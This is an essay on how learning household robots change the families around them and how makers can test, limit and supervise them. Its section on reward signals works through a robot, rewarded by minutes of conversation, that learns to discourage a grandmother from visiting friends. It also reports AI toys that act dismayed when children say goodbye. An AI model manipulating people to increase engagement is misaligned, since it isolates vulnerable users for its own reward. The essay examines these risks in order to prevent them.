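The framework still doesn't settle which norm should take priority. Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. But a child who grows up in the uncle's family may well learn to mock him too. Malle's answer helps only if the community is larger than the household, and defenders of social acceptability have to say the same.

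A maker also cannot simply install moral competence in a robot. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that nobody had a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Language models may have narrowed that gap since then, but even the strongest one in NormGym invented rules. A maker therefore still needs a procedure for deciding what the robot does when norms conflict.

### Five procedures at a bedroom door

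After some jewellery disappeared, the parents told the helper robot to keep visiting carers out of their bedroom. One morning, with the rest of the family out, the grandmother goes in to look for a cardigan. The carer and the robot hear a thud and a groan. The robot is standing in the doorway, and the carer asks it to move.

| Procedure | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor of protections that no setting or learning can change | Moves aside at once, if the floor forbids keeping help from an injured person | It covers only what somebody listed |
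| Owner's word | Keeps the carer out | The owner didn't foresee the case, or is causing the harm |
| Majority behaviour | Keeps the carer out, because carers never go in | Ordinary days show little about emergencies |
| Asking those present | Moves aside if the grandmother asks for help | She may be unconscious, confused or afraid |
| Referral to a responsible human | Calls somebody and waits | Nobody may answer in time |

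Illustrative numbers show why the floor works well here. Suppose letting the carer in does 5 units of harm to the parents' privacy, and keeping help from an injured person does 100. The robot should then move if the chance of an injury is above 5%, and a groan after a thud surely puts it above that. A dishonest carer could claim to have heard a groan, so if the robot has heard nothing itself, it should look into the room before deciding.

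The list of minimum rules that a maker sets for all its robots has to be short. If the maker added everything its staff considered bad manners, it would impose their customs on every home.

The parents' instruction is reasonable on other mornings, since it is their bedroom. They would probably be horrified that the robot followed it on this one. Obeying it would be more dangerous if they wanted to keep the carer out so that she wouldn't see bruises.

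A robot that follows majority behaviour might watch 40 visits by carers and never see anyone enter the bedroom. With a uniform prior, it would estimate the chance that the next carer goes in as (0 + 1)/(40 + 2) ≈ 2%. But none of those visits included a fall. If the robot counted what people in general do when they hear somebody fall, it would estimate a high chance instead, so the result depends on whose behaviour it counts and in what situation.

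Asking the grandmother respects the person with the most at stake. She may be conscious and not want the carer to see her undressed, in which case the robot can offer to bring a blanket first or call her daughter. If she doesn't reply, the robot should treat her silence as a sign of danger, not a refusal. It should also be cautious if she says she is fine while a relative she fears is listening.

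Referring a conflict to a person is suitable when the decision can wait. If each minute on the floor does the grandmother 2 units of harm, ten minutes spent trying to reach her daughter do 20, four times the harm of letting the carer in. The daughter also helped make the rule, so the robot needs a contact outside the family, such as a nurse, for complaints about the household.

Malle's article opens with a cancer patient begging a robot nurse for more morphine when the supervising doctor isn't available, so the robot can't refer the decision to the doctor. The robot needs a default for such moments, and the safer default is usually the action that people can undo. The nurse robot should therefore keep calling other doctors and nurses without giving the dose, since it can't take back the morphine. The helper robot should let the carer in, since it can close the door again later.

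A maker can combine the procedures by giving each the decisions it handles best. The robot applies the floor first. If that doesn't settle the matter, it asks the person who would bear the harm, and refers the question to somebody else if there is time. The owner decides matters that affect only the household, and the robot follows the majority on conventions such as which side to pass on. In the uncle's home, the floor would stop the robot from imitating him. The robot could then ask him in private whether he minds the teasing, because in some families everyone enjoys it.

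When the parents come home, the helper robot should tell them that it let the carer into their bedroom, and why. They may decide to lock the jewellery away and drop the rule, or to keep the rule for ordinary mornings. But they shouldn't be able to make the robot block the door the next time somebody falls.

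## Checking how the robot changes the people around it

The parents change the robot's behaviour on purpose when they change a rule about their bedroom door, but the robot also changes the family's behaviour, even if nobody decides that it should. Suppose it starts by doing 20 of the 100 small jobs the grandmother would otherwise do for herself each week, such as fetching a cardigan or filling the kettle. As she gets used to the help, she leaves it more jobs, and the number it does grows by a fifth every week. In this illustration, it does about 50 of the jobs after five weeks and 86 after eight.

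The robot's estimate of how much help she needs is accurate every week, but its own help has created much of the need. This is mutual adaptation, in which the robot and the people around it adapt to each other, and each learns from behaviour it helped to cause. The robot's log would look the same if she were ill, so the family can only tell the difference by seeing what she does when the robot is away. If she soon goes back to doing 80 of the jobs, she had only got into the habit of relying on the robot. If she doesn't, she may have lost strength, and somebody should find out why.

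Norms can shift in the same way. If the family gets tired of correcting the robot for crossing the carpet and stops, the robot may learn that crossing it is now allowed.

In the main experiments, the researchers fixed the robot's behaviour in advance, so the results show how a robot can change people but not how a learning robot would respond to those changes.

### Children who repeat a robot's mistakes

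In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a target line. The other members of the group were actors, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them in 32% of those rounds, although the right answer was obvious.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the experiment with three small Nao robots. Sixty adults did the task alone, with three human actors or with the robots. The adults were significantly less accurate when the actors gave wrong answers, but the robots' wrong answers had no significant effect.

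The 43 children, aged seven to nine, did the task either alone or with the robots. Those with the robots were less accurate, but only in the rounds when the robots were wrong, so the robots weren't just distracting them. In those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random between the two wrong lines. The 74% is a share of the children's errors, not of all their answers.

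Some of the robots' influence may have come from the adult experimenter, who treated them as proper participants. The experiment had no comparison group in which other children gave the wrong answers, so it can't show whether robots sway a child more than classmates do.

A robot may still influence adults when they are unsure. Those in the study could see the right answer for themselves, whereas the people who followed a robot through smoke or took tablets when it told them to were less sure. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) cites research in which people typically conformed to robots only when they were unsure what to do. A grandmother who can't remember whether she has eaten lunch is unsure in this way several times a day.

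In Asch's later work, people conformed much less when one other person broke with the group, and those who wrote their answers down privately tended to resist the pressure. These findings suggest that when the robot helps the six-year-old with his sums, it should ask for his answer before giving its own, and his parents should correct the robot aloud when it is wrong.

### How a question can weaken a norm

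Suppose a boy tells a robot to drop a phone in the bath, and there are two phones on the shelf. Many dialogue programs clarify ambiguous requests before checking whether they are acceptable, so a robot using one would ask which phone he means. It might refuse once he answers, but its question would already have suggested that it was willing.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested how a robot's clarifying question affects people's moral judgments. In an online study, 58 people watched a video introducing a Pepper robot in a laboratory, then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers there, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7. Half then watched a video in which a man asked the robot to knock over the computer, and the robot asked whether he meant the left one or the right one. The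 other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then gave the rating again.

Ratings rose more among people who had seen the robot ask which computer to knock over. The difference was about one standard deviation (95% credible interval 0.5 to 1.6). These people also became more likely to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with knocking one over.

That is a large effect for a ten-second video, but the robot may not have caused it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that people could have changed their minds because of the man's request, or simply because they had to think a second time about knocking over a computer. Viewers may also have inferred that the computers weren't important. A third group that saw the robot refuse the same request would help separate these explanations. The researchers planned to study refusals, rebukes and questions such as "Do you really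 want me to knock over a computer?"

Without waiting for the answer, a maker can have the robot check whether a request is acceptable before asking which object the person means. This is worth doing even if the man's request turns out to explain the whole effect.

### A robot that gives way

People usually pay more attention to somebody who has paid attention to them, and Zonca and colleagues tested whether this holds for robots. Participants briefly saw two dots on a tablet and tried to reproduce the distance between them. They then saw a partner's estimate and could move their own answer towards it. One group believed the partner was iCub, a humanoid robot they had met beforehand, and the other believed it was a computer. In both groups, the estimates came from the same algorithm, which was more accurate than any participant. On average, people still moved only 35% of the way towards the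 robot's answer and 26% of the way towards the computer's.

In the next part, the person and the partner took turns making the final decision. In one condition, the partner changed its answer to be much closer to the person's, and in another it hardly changed its answer.

People tend to reward another person for giving way, but they followed the yielding robot only about as much as the stubborn one. The more their partner yielded, the less competent they thought it was compared with themselves. They hid their loss of confidence in the yielding robot, still moving as far towards its answers as before. Zonca and colleagues suggest that they didn't want a considerate partner to see that they thought less of it. People's own first estimates also became less accurate with the yielding robot, while their estimates improved with the computer.

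A robot that agrees with the grandmother about everything could therefore make her judgement worse without changing how often she takes its advice. Her family would notice only if they checked how well she judges things on her own.

### How people talk to each other

A robot can also improve relations between people. Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, put 153 people into 51 groups of three, each with a Nao robot. Each group played 30 rounds of a railway-building game in which one player's mistake made the whole group fail. After each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark, such as admitting an error, made a neutral remark about the task, or said nothing.

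| | Vulnerable remarks | Neutral remarks | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average talking time per person over the game | 254 seconds | 124 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Talk between people, all groups together | 178 minutes | 83 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Talk to the robot, all groups together | 24 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |

People directed 12% of their talk to the vulnerable robot and 11% to the neutral one, so the vulnerable robot didn't draw attention away from the other players. People who played with it described their group as more positive and more fun than people in the other groups did, though not as more supportive. With a silent robot, one or two people did more of the talking.

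Most of the players hardly knew each other, so a family that already talks at dinner may have less to gain. The helper robot shouldn't act hurt to start a conversation, because people find it hard to refuse a robot that seems upset. It could instead say that it dropped the spoon.

Conversation with a machine may also affect people's generosity. In *The effect of conversation on altruism* (2024), Maalouly, Yamazaki and colleagues had younger and older adults decide how much money to share with a representative of future generations, before and after talking to it. The representative was a person, a robot called Telenoid or a loudspeaker. People shared more on average after the conversation, with no significant difference between the three. There was no comparison group without a conversation, so some of the increase could have come from making the decision a second time. Still, companies whose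 robots can sell things should test whether a friendly chat makes older people spend more.

### What has been repeated, and for how long

| Effect | Has anyone found it more than once? | When the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Children repeat robots' wrong answers | One experiment | During one session at school |
| Adults resist robots when the answer is obvious | Yes, an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues with four Nao robots had the same result | During one session |
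| A robot's question weakens a norm | Yes, but the earlier experiments, which used written dialogues, came from the same laboratory | Straight after a ten-second video |
| People lose confidence in a robot that gives way | One experiment, although reciprocity between people is well established | During one session |
| A robot's vulnerable remarks get people talking | In part: a limited version of the same game made people more engaged with the robot and more likely to console teammates | During one game, where the gap over the neutral robot widened from round to round |

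None of these experiments shows that a change outlasted the session. A family lives with its robot for months, and in that time a small effect could fade as the novelty wears off or grow as the robot and the family keep influencing each other.

### When time together is the reward

People can become emotionally dependent on a robot that has no learned policy, just as children become attached to teddy bears. But a learning robot can make dependence more likely if its learning signal rewards the behaviour that causes it.

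Suppose the robot's reward is the number of minutes the grandmother spends talking to it. A friend has invited her to tea. If she goes, she will talk to the robot for 10 minutes that afternoon, and if she stays at home, for 60. When the robot says "Have a lovely time", she goes 90% of the time. When it says "It's raining, and I'll miss you", she goes 60% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. Encouraging her brings the robot

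0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 minutes

on average, and discouraging her brings

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 minutes.

A robot that tries both encouraging her to see her friends and discouraging her will learn to discourage her, although nobody at the company mentioned her friends. If a friend gets tired of being refused and stops inviting her, the robot's reward rises again.

A bonus for each outing would have to be worth more than 50 minutes of conversation to reverse this, because it adds 0.9 of its value to one option and 0.6 to the other. A bonus that large might teach the robot to nag her into going out when she is tired. Leaving both conversation time and outings out of the reward would be safer. The robot could instead learn from whether she followed the plans she had made before it raised the subject. This could still fail, because over several months the robot could influence what she plans.

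Removing minutes of use from the robot's reward isn't enough if the reward includes something else that rises with them, as smiles, star ratings and renewed subscriptions can. A maker can also produce the same result by keeping whichever version of the software people use more, just as keeping the version that scores better can produce pushy pavement robots.

### What deployed products do

The evidence that products discourage people from leaving comes mainly from AI toys, often soft toys with a chatbot inside. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested such toys for an American consumer organisation in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. FlowingData (2025) quotes their finding that two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go. A news release from NYPIRG (2025), a New York consumer group, also mentions toys that "act dismayed when you say you have to leave".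 The two accounts seem to describe the same tests, so they don't independently confirm each other.

These accounts don't show why the toys behaved like this. A company may have rewarded long conversations in training or scripted the lines. A language model could have learned reluctant goodbyes from human dialogue. A buyer can ask the maker what the robot's learning signal contains, and can test the robot by saying goodbye 20 times and recording its replies.

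Some companies have a financial reason to encourage attachment. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers tested a small robot called Miko 3 and two other AI toys. They found features that encourage bonding, such as remembering conversations and using the child's name. They also report that some toys sold as companions limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child may become attached before the parents have to pay. In a poll by the organisation, 22% of parents said they wanted an AI toy to be a companion and 56% said they didn't. The researchers didn't measure whether children became dependent on the toys.

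Two news articles raise plausible concerns that toys may replace people, but neither gives measurements. Business Standard's *Chatbot teddies for three-year-olds?* reports that makers advertise "endless conversations" and warns that time with a toy may leave less time for practising friendship. In Financial Express' *Not a child’s play*, Cambridge researcher Emily Goodacre worries that children may confide their feelings to a toy instead of an adult.

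A colder robot wouldn't necessarily be better. Goodacre's team watched children under five play with AI toys. When one child told a toy they loved it, it replied with something about guidelines. The six-year-old's robot could thank him and suggest that he also tell his grandmother about his day.

### Benefits, and what happens when the robot goes

The risk of dependence has to be weighed against the emotional benefits that both the review of robots in later life and the care home trial point to. The trial found no significant change in loneliness, so there is better reason to try a robot for low mood than for loneliness.

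A robot can make somebody happier while she has it and leave her worse off when it goes. Suppose the grandmother spent 10 hours a week with friends and relatives before the robot came. After six months she spends 14 hours a week with the robot and 7 with people. If the company closes or the family can't pay the subscription, she is left with just the 7 hours with people. Her friends may not realise she wants them to call again. She could also lose her reminders and her fall alarm on the same day.

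This suggests measuring dependence by comparing how a person manages after losing the robot with how she managed before she had it. Somebody who loses her glasses sees about as badly as she did before she had them. The grandmother's dependence on the robot is harmful to the extent that losing it leaves her worse off than she was before she had it. The laboratory experiments and toy tests can't show how often this happens, because none of them followed people who had lived with a robot and then lost it.

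Andriella and colleagues include the end of a robot's life as one of six phases of personalisation, alongside design and data collection. The maker of a companion robot should plan that phase before the first sale. Reminders and alarms should keep working without the company's servers, and the contract should promise several months' notice before the robot is shut down. During those months, the robot can gradually talk less while the family arranges visits.

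### A trial with an agreed end

A family, care home or manufacturer can run a trial to find out how a robot affects the people around it.

1. Before delivery, choose one main outcome, such as hours spent with other people, rather than a long list.
2. Record that outcome for four weeks before the robot arrives. Use a diary or an interviewer, since the robot's logs can't show what people do elsewhere.
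3. Compare homes that have the robot with similar homes that don't, chosen by lot.
4. Measure people who don't use the robot as well as those who do.
5. Take the robot away after several months, and measure again two weeks and three months later.
6. Write down in advance which results will end the trial early, and who will decide.

The comparison in step 3 matters because life changes anyway. If hours with people fall from 10 to 8 in homes with a robot and from 10 to 9 in homes without one, perhaps because winter has come, the robot accounts for only one of the two lost hours. The number of homes needed in each group is roughly

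n = 16(σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the change from home to home and δ is the smallest effect worth finding. This gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With σ = 4 hours, a maker needs 64 homes per group to detect a difference of 2 hours, and 256 to detect a difference of 1 hour.

A single family can't do this, but it can alternate months with and without the robot. That would reveal a large effect, provided the effect fades once the robot is removed.

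The homes without a robot should get something else, such as a weekly visit from a volunteer. This makes disappointment less likely to distort the result, as it may have done in the care homes. The comparison is also more useful, because a robot that is better than nothing may still be worse than a visitor who costs the same.

For the helper robot's household, the outcomes and limits might look like this. The limits are illustrative.

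| Person | What to measure | Result that ends the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | Hours with other people, and everyday jobs she can do while the robot is out | A fall of more than 2 hours a week in two fortnights running |
| Six-year-old | Whether he still gives the robot's wrong answer when it has left the room | He keeps doing so after an adult has corrected it |
| Fifteen-year-old | How often she visits her grandmother's room now that the robot fetches things | Visits fall by half and stay there for a month |
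| Friend who comes to tea | How often she visits, and whether the robot makes her uncomfortable | She stops coming because of it |

The limit for the grandmother requires two bad fortnights in a row because her hours vary anyway. If chance alone produces such a fall in one fortnight out of five, and one fortnight doesn't affect the next, ending the trial after a single bad fortnight would give a 74% chance of a false alarm over 12 weeks. Requiring two in a row cuts this to 16%. A serious event, such as the robot talking her out of calling a doctor, should end the trial at once.

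The parents save time thanks to the robot and its maker earns money from it, so someone else should check the results, such as a nurse or a relative who lives elsewhere. The grandmother can end the trial at any time without giving a reason. The decision is harder if her hours with people have fallen below the limit and she wants to keep the robot. It is her choice, but the robot may have influenced it. The robot should therefore be taken away for a month, as agreed, and the nurse should then show her the figures and ask her again.

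## Testing and supervising a robot that keeps learning

The nurse's figures describe how the robot behaved during the trial. If it keeps learning after it returns to the family, it may soon follow a different policy that nobody has tested. Every test before delivery has this weakness, because it covers only the policy the robot had at the time.

Even if the robot doesn't change after testing, a test proves less than people expect. Suppose the robot hands the grandmother a full cup 300 times without a spill. A robot that spills one cup in 100 on average would still get through 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so the testers can't confidently rule out a failure rate of about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, they can't confidently rule out a rate of about 3/n.

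Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right makes 100 mistakes a day. Most will be harmless, such as dropping a sock outside the basket. The maker might want fewer than one mistake per million movements to injure somebody. Showing that would take 3 million movements without an injury. One robot would need 300 days to make that many, and it could have learned a great deal by then.

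The maker therefore has to put some behaviour beyond the reach of learning before it tests anything else.

### Limits that learning can't change

The first things to limit are the robot's speed and force. 1X's product page *NEO* lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms), a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so the robot would hit somebody with about 20 times as much energy at a full run as at a walk. A robot rewarded for finishing chores quickly could learn to use that speed. A speed cap in the motor controller prevents this, provided the learned policy can't change the cap.

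The maker can also rule out whole activities. 1X has blocked cooking on its first NEO robots, according to SMARTmania. The helper robot's list of fixed behaviours would include the earlier minimum rules, such as always checking when somebody says she has fallen.

A safe distance is harder to set in advance, because it depends on where people are. A separate program called a safety filter can maintain it by checking each movement command and, if the command would break a limit, changing it as little as possible. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that keeps the robot farther from people than from furniture.

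1. Laser scanners and a depth camera map the space around the robot. A vision program picks out the people, and a tracker follows them after they leave the camera's view.
2. The filter calculates a safety value, h, for every position. It is 0 at the surface of an obstacle and positive in free space.
3. It also calculates a field of arrows that point away from obstacles. The arrows are stronger around people, and they steer the robot past people on a chosen side.
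4. A planner looks a short way ahead and finds velocities close to the commanded ones that don't let h fall too fast.
5. A second, faster filter makes a final correction before the command reaches the legs.

In a simplified version with one obstacle straight ahead, the robot may approach at no more than

γh/b,

where h is the remaining distance, b is the strength of the arrows and γ sets how cautious the filter is. Yang and colleagues used strengths of 1.7 for people and 0.5 for objects in one test. If γ is 1 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach a chair at 1 metre per second but a person at only 0.29. As the distance shrinks to 0, so does the permitted speed.

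In that test, a person walked a robot dog into a dead end and then stood still, so the robot had to settle somewhere between the person and the walls. When the settings for people and walls were equally strong, it settled almost exactly in the middle. When the setting for people was stronger, it settled about 32 centimetres further from the person. An operator supplied the original commands, but the filter could handle commands from a learned policy in the same way.

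Yang and colleagues prove that a robot obeying the rule can't enter an obstacle, though the proof assumes that it moves exactly as commanded and keeps facing the same way. They also acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the robot perceives its surroundings. If the six-year-old is playing under a blanket and the vision program mistakes him for furniture, the filter will let the robot approach him more than three times as fast. Learning could therefore weaken the filter indirectly, by changing the program that recognises people. The maker should freeze that program too, and replace it only through a tested update.

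The researchers set the strengths and the passing side by hand. The passing side could safely be a local setting, because the arrows that control it act away from the obstacle's surface and don't weaken the limit there.

No such formula exists for forbidden speech, such as telling the grandmother that her friends are tired of her. The maker needs a separate check on what the robot is about to say, and that check will make mistakes. Research may help less here. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions.

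### Testing how the robot learns

The maker has to find out how the robot's behavior could change within the fixed limits. It can start many identical copies in simulated households, let them learn for several simulated months and compare the results.

Testing one copy of the robot per household isn't enough, as a small example shows. The robot keeps a score for reminding the grandmother about her tablets without being asked. The score starts at 0, and each reaction moves it a fifth of the way towards +1 for thanks or −1 for a scolding. The robot speaks up if the score is 0 or higher and otherwise waits to be asked. At random, she thanks it nine times out of ten and scolds it the rest of the time.

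If the first reaction is a scolding, the score falls to −0.2 and the robot stops reminding her. If the first is thanks and the second a scolding, the score rises to 0.2 and then falls to −0.04, and the robot also stops. The first case happens to 10% of the copies and the second to 9%, so 19% stop after at most two reminders. They never start again, because a robot that gives no reminders gets no thanks to raise its score. All the copies had the same grandmother, who was usually pleased, and a tester who ran only one copy would have had an 81% chance of missing this early failure.

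The simulated families should also include difficult ones.

| Household | What its simulated people do | Sign that learning has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | They object to only one broken rule in five | The copy takes silence for permission |
| Contradictory | The mother forbids a second meal for the cat, and the boy praises it | The copy obeys whoever reacts most often |
| Forgetful | The grandmother is often wrong about where things are | The copy stops responding when she calls for help |
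| Hostile | Somebody gives 30 honest answers and then lies | The copy accepts a false change to her tablets |
| Timid | Everyone steps aside and nobody complains | The copy passes closer and faster each month |
| Changing | A baby arrives in the fourth month | The copy keeps to its old routes and speeds |

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) lists clutter, walking aids, changing light and noise among the things that make these homes hard for robots.

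At the end, every copy should retake the tests that the original passed. Testers should look more closely at the worst copies than at the average, because the average can be 98% even when the robot has become useless in a few homes. They can also remove the hostile person and see whether the copy recovers, or repeat a run with the same words in a different accent.

As with the 300 cups, if none of 300 copies turns dangerous, up to about 1% of delivered robots still might. In a fleet of 10,000, that would be up to about 100 robots in people's homes.

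Those homes may also differ from the simulated ones, just as a living room differs from NormGym's scripted café. Language models can simulate more varied people, but several of the small models tested in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated too readily, so a simulated family based on them may cooperate more than a real one would. Simulation is good for exposing bad ways of learning, but the maker needs to test the robot with real people to find out how they react.

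### A trial in stages

A cautious maker adds people and freedom gradually, and sets the conditions for moving on before each stage begins.

1. Staff use the robot in a test home and deliberately teach it bad habits.
2. A few families use it with learning in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have changed but doesn't act on it. Staff check the proposed changes.
3. The same families use it with learning switched on, within narrow limits.
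4. More families join, and the robot starts going outdoors with an observer.

CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that in August 2026 start-ups were only beginning to test humanoids for home use, and experts expected wide adoption to take years.

*From Framework to Reliable Practice* (Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos, 2025) describes a small trial in a public place. An ARI robot was set up as a receptionist at a Norwegian university college, and 35 people, nearly all staff and students, used it and completed a survey. Of those who answered, 80% rated its physical safety positively and 79% its usability, but only 61% its accessibility, a difference that an overall satisfaction score would have hidden. Participants pointed out that the screen was at a difficult height for wheelchair users and that the robot couldn't take spoken input.

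Ratings are poor evidence on other points. In the same survey, 85% of respondents were positive about the robot's cybersecurity, which people can't judge by talking to a robot receptionist. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend practical measures such as false alarms per day, staff workload and the time needed to recover from a fault.

The Norwegian volunteers had also read an information sheet and given consent. Passers-by who meet the helper robot will have done neither, and the people at most risk may be rare among them. To rule out a 1% rate of harm to wheelchair users, the maker needs about 300 encounters with them, all without harm. If wheelchair users make up one encounter in 100, the robot would have to meet about 30,000 passers-by to include that many. It makes more sense to pay wheelchair users to take part in a test, with an observer ready to stop the robot.

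### How far it may change, and who decides

After delivery, the maker can limit each change in the robot's behaviour, but small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the robot stands 1.2 metres from people when it talks to them and may reduce this distance by at most 5% a week. After 14 weeks, it could stand 0.59 metres away. The robot needs a limit on its total change from the tested version as well as on each change.

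Such limits also make testing easier. If learning can adjust only ten settings, each within a fixed range, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values, and the maker can simulate them all before delivery. This would catch a robot that is acceptably fast, acceptably close and acceptably quiet, but frightening when it is all three. (Trouble could still lie between the extremes, so the maker should sample those combinations too.)

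A learned network has no such list of settings, so the maker can instead replay a fixed set of situations and count how often the changed policy acts differently from the tested one. The maker might allow differences in 5% of ordinary situations, but none when somebody has fallen or said "stop".

Some changes need a person's decision, and the right person isn't always the one who pays for the robot. 1X lets NEO's owner steer the robot from anywhere in the world with an app and a headset. In the helper robot's household, the parents could use a similar feature to look into the grandmother's room from the office. She should be able to refuse, or choose in advance who decides for her if she no longer can. The limits in this table are illustrative.

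| What might change | What learning may do alone | Who may decide on more |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking volume | Adjust it by up to 10 decibels | Whoever the robot is talking to |
| Distance in conversation | Keep it between 0.9 and 2 metres | Each person for himself or herself, but never below the maker's minimum |
| Time of the tablet reminder | Nothing | The daughter, once the pharmacy has confirmed the change |
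| Rules for shared rooms | Propose a rule | Either parent |
| Cameras and remote sessions in the grandmother's room | Nothing | The grandmother |
| Force and top speed | Nothing | The maker, through a tested update |

Anyone should be able to stop the robot without permission, but restarting it should require permission, because otherwise a six-year-old may restart it before an adult has found out what was wrong.

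Interests can conflict more sharply in a care home. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and that staff may value time-saving automation while families want human contact. A home could let staff set the robot's rounds and let each resident decide whether it enters their room and what it records. Staff need personal logins so that someone is answerable for each change they make. The researchers also want care workers to be able to understand and adjust a robot's behaviour without specialist help.

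### Noticing drift

For every lasting change, the log should record the old and new behaviour, the event that caused the change and the person whose reaction the robot learned from. A family can use an explanation like "Since Tuesday I wait until the programme ends, because you asked me to twice" more easily than a file of numbers.

A log won't show whether a series of reasonable changes has made the robot worse. Complaints are one sign. Suppose people normally complain twice in 200 interactions, and in the latest 200 they complain six times. If complaints occur independently at the usual rate, the chance of six or more is

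1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 1.7%.

The six complaints justify a review but don't prove drift. For example, four of them may have come from a cousin who dislikes robots and was staying for the week. A company that checks 1,000 robots in this way should also expect about 17 false alarms in every round.

The check also often misses real increases. If the true rate has doubled to four complaints in 200 interactions, the chance of six or more is only 21%, so an alarm would take nearly five rounds on average. Counting over 800 interactions works better. Setting the alarm at 15 complaints gives the same 1.7% chance of a false alarm but detects a doubled rate 63% of the time. Because the larger count takes longer, a maker can run both checks, and should review any serious complaint at once.

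Complaints can also fall because people have given up complaining, so the maker should run the robot's current policy through the fixed situations in simulation every month. If complaints have risen but the robot behaves as before in simulation, the cause is probably a change in the household, such as a new carer or a rearranged kitchen. If the simulation shows the robot interrupting people more than it used to, it has drifted, even if nobody has complained.

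### Pause, reset and rollback

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that people be able to reset, pause and review a robot's adaptations. Pausing stops further learning but keeps what the robot has already learned, which is useful while guests are staying. A reset clears what the robot has learned in that home, so the family has to teach it again. Rolling the robot back to an earlier, checked version loses less.

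Rollback can do harm if the robot stores facts and behaviour together. Suppose the robot becomes pushy in May and the family restores the March version. If the pharmacy changed the grandmother's tablets in April, the robot may go back to the old schedule. The robot should store prescriptions, allergies and people's refusals in a separate record that rollback doesn't change.

The maker also has to keep old versions long enough to restore one from before a problem began. If the robot has 200 interactions a week and a doubled complaint rate takes five weeks to notice, last week's version already has the problem. And if the boy taught the robot to leave the room when he shouts, he will teach the restored March version the same thing unless somebody changes how much his shouting affects what the robot learns.

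### One robot or the whole fleet

If each robot learns separately, any damage is limited to one household and its recordings stay at home. But each robot then has little evidence to learn from, and 10,000 robots become 10,000 slightly different products to supervise.

When robots share updates, the maker can test one version thoroughly, and discovering a rare danger in one home can protect the others. But a bad update reaches every home, and shared updates may also replace one family's unusual but harmless custom with what most families do.

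Releasing an update to a few robots first reduces the risk if the maker waits long enough. Suppose a new version causes an average of one injury per 1,000 days of use. If 100 robots run it for a week, or 700 days of use in total, there is about a 50% chance that no injury occurs. If the maker then sent the update to all 10,000 robots, it would cause about ten injuries a day. Extending the trial to 30 days would reduce the chance of seeing no injuries to about 5%.

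It is reasonable to let each robot learn personal preferences at home, within its limits, but to change skills such as walking or handing over a cup only through tested updates. The family should be able to put off an update, unless it fixes a safety problem, and go back to the previous version if they prefer it.

### What the robot records, and who sees it

A robot can't learn from a scolding unless it records who spoke, what they said and what it had just done. To learn the family's norms, it also has to observe moments that don't involve it, such as a father glaring at his son. The Norwegian robot receptionist avoided much of this privacy problem because Oruma and colleagues covered its cameras, stored the names and email addresses people typed in on the robot itself, and deleted them on request. However, covering the cameras also prevents a robot from learning from facial expressions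 such as frowns.

The robot can keep less, though, by storing summaries instead of raw data, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend. For example, it could store the line "An adult objected when the boy crossed the carpet with the television on" and no images of the family. But if the adult was objecting to muddy shoes, the family couldn't check what happened with the recording deleted. The robot could keep the clip for a week, ask what the objection was about and then delete it.

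Remote operators see much more than a summary. A 1X employee guiding a NEO looks through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level and, according to BGR, can also hear through the robot. The owner has to let the employee in and can end the session at any time. SMARTmania reports that 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. But blurring people doesn't hide their voices or the letters on the table, and the robot can't clean a bathroom that is off limits. Visitors may not know what the blue lights at the robot's ears mean, so the robot should tell them that somebody is connected.

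TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that it doesn't sell the data it collects in homes or use it to profile customers. It also quotes a Reddit user who fears that police with a warrant could make an operator search a home through the robot. That fear is speculative, but a company's promise doesn't bind a court. Buyers should ask whether opting out of data sharing covers remote sessions, and what happens to data the company has already used.

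Deleting a recording may not delete what the robot learned from it. If a scolding lowers the robot's score for speaking up from 0 to −0.2, erasing the video leaves the score at −0.2. With a single score, the maker could work out the correction from a complete log, but couldn't recover the thanks the robot missed because it spoke up less often afterwards. In a large network, one recording shifts many numbers slightly, and later training builds on the result. The reliable fixes are to retrain without the recording or return to a version from before it, and a company is unlikely to do either for one family.

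Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* describes a proposal that would require makers to delete data within set periods and irreversibly erase everything on a scrapped robot. Erasing the robot wouldn't remove what the company's shared model had learned from it. This is another reason to keep what a robot learns from a household in a separate file. The family can then delete that learning completely, as long as none of it has gone into a shared update.

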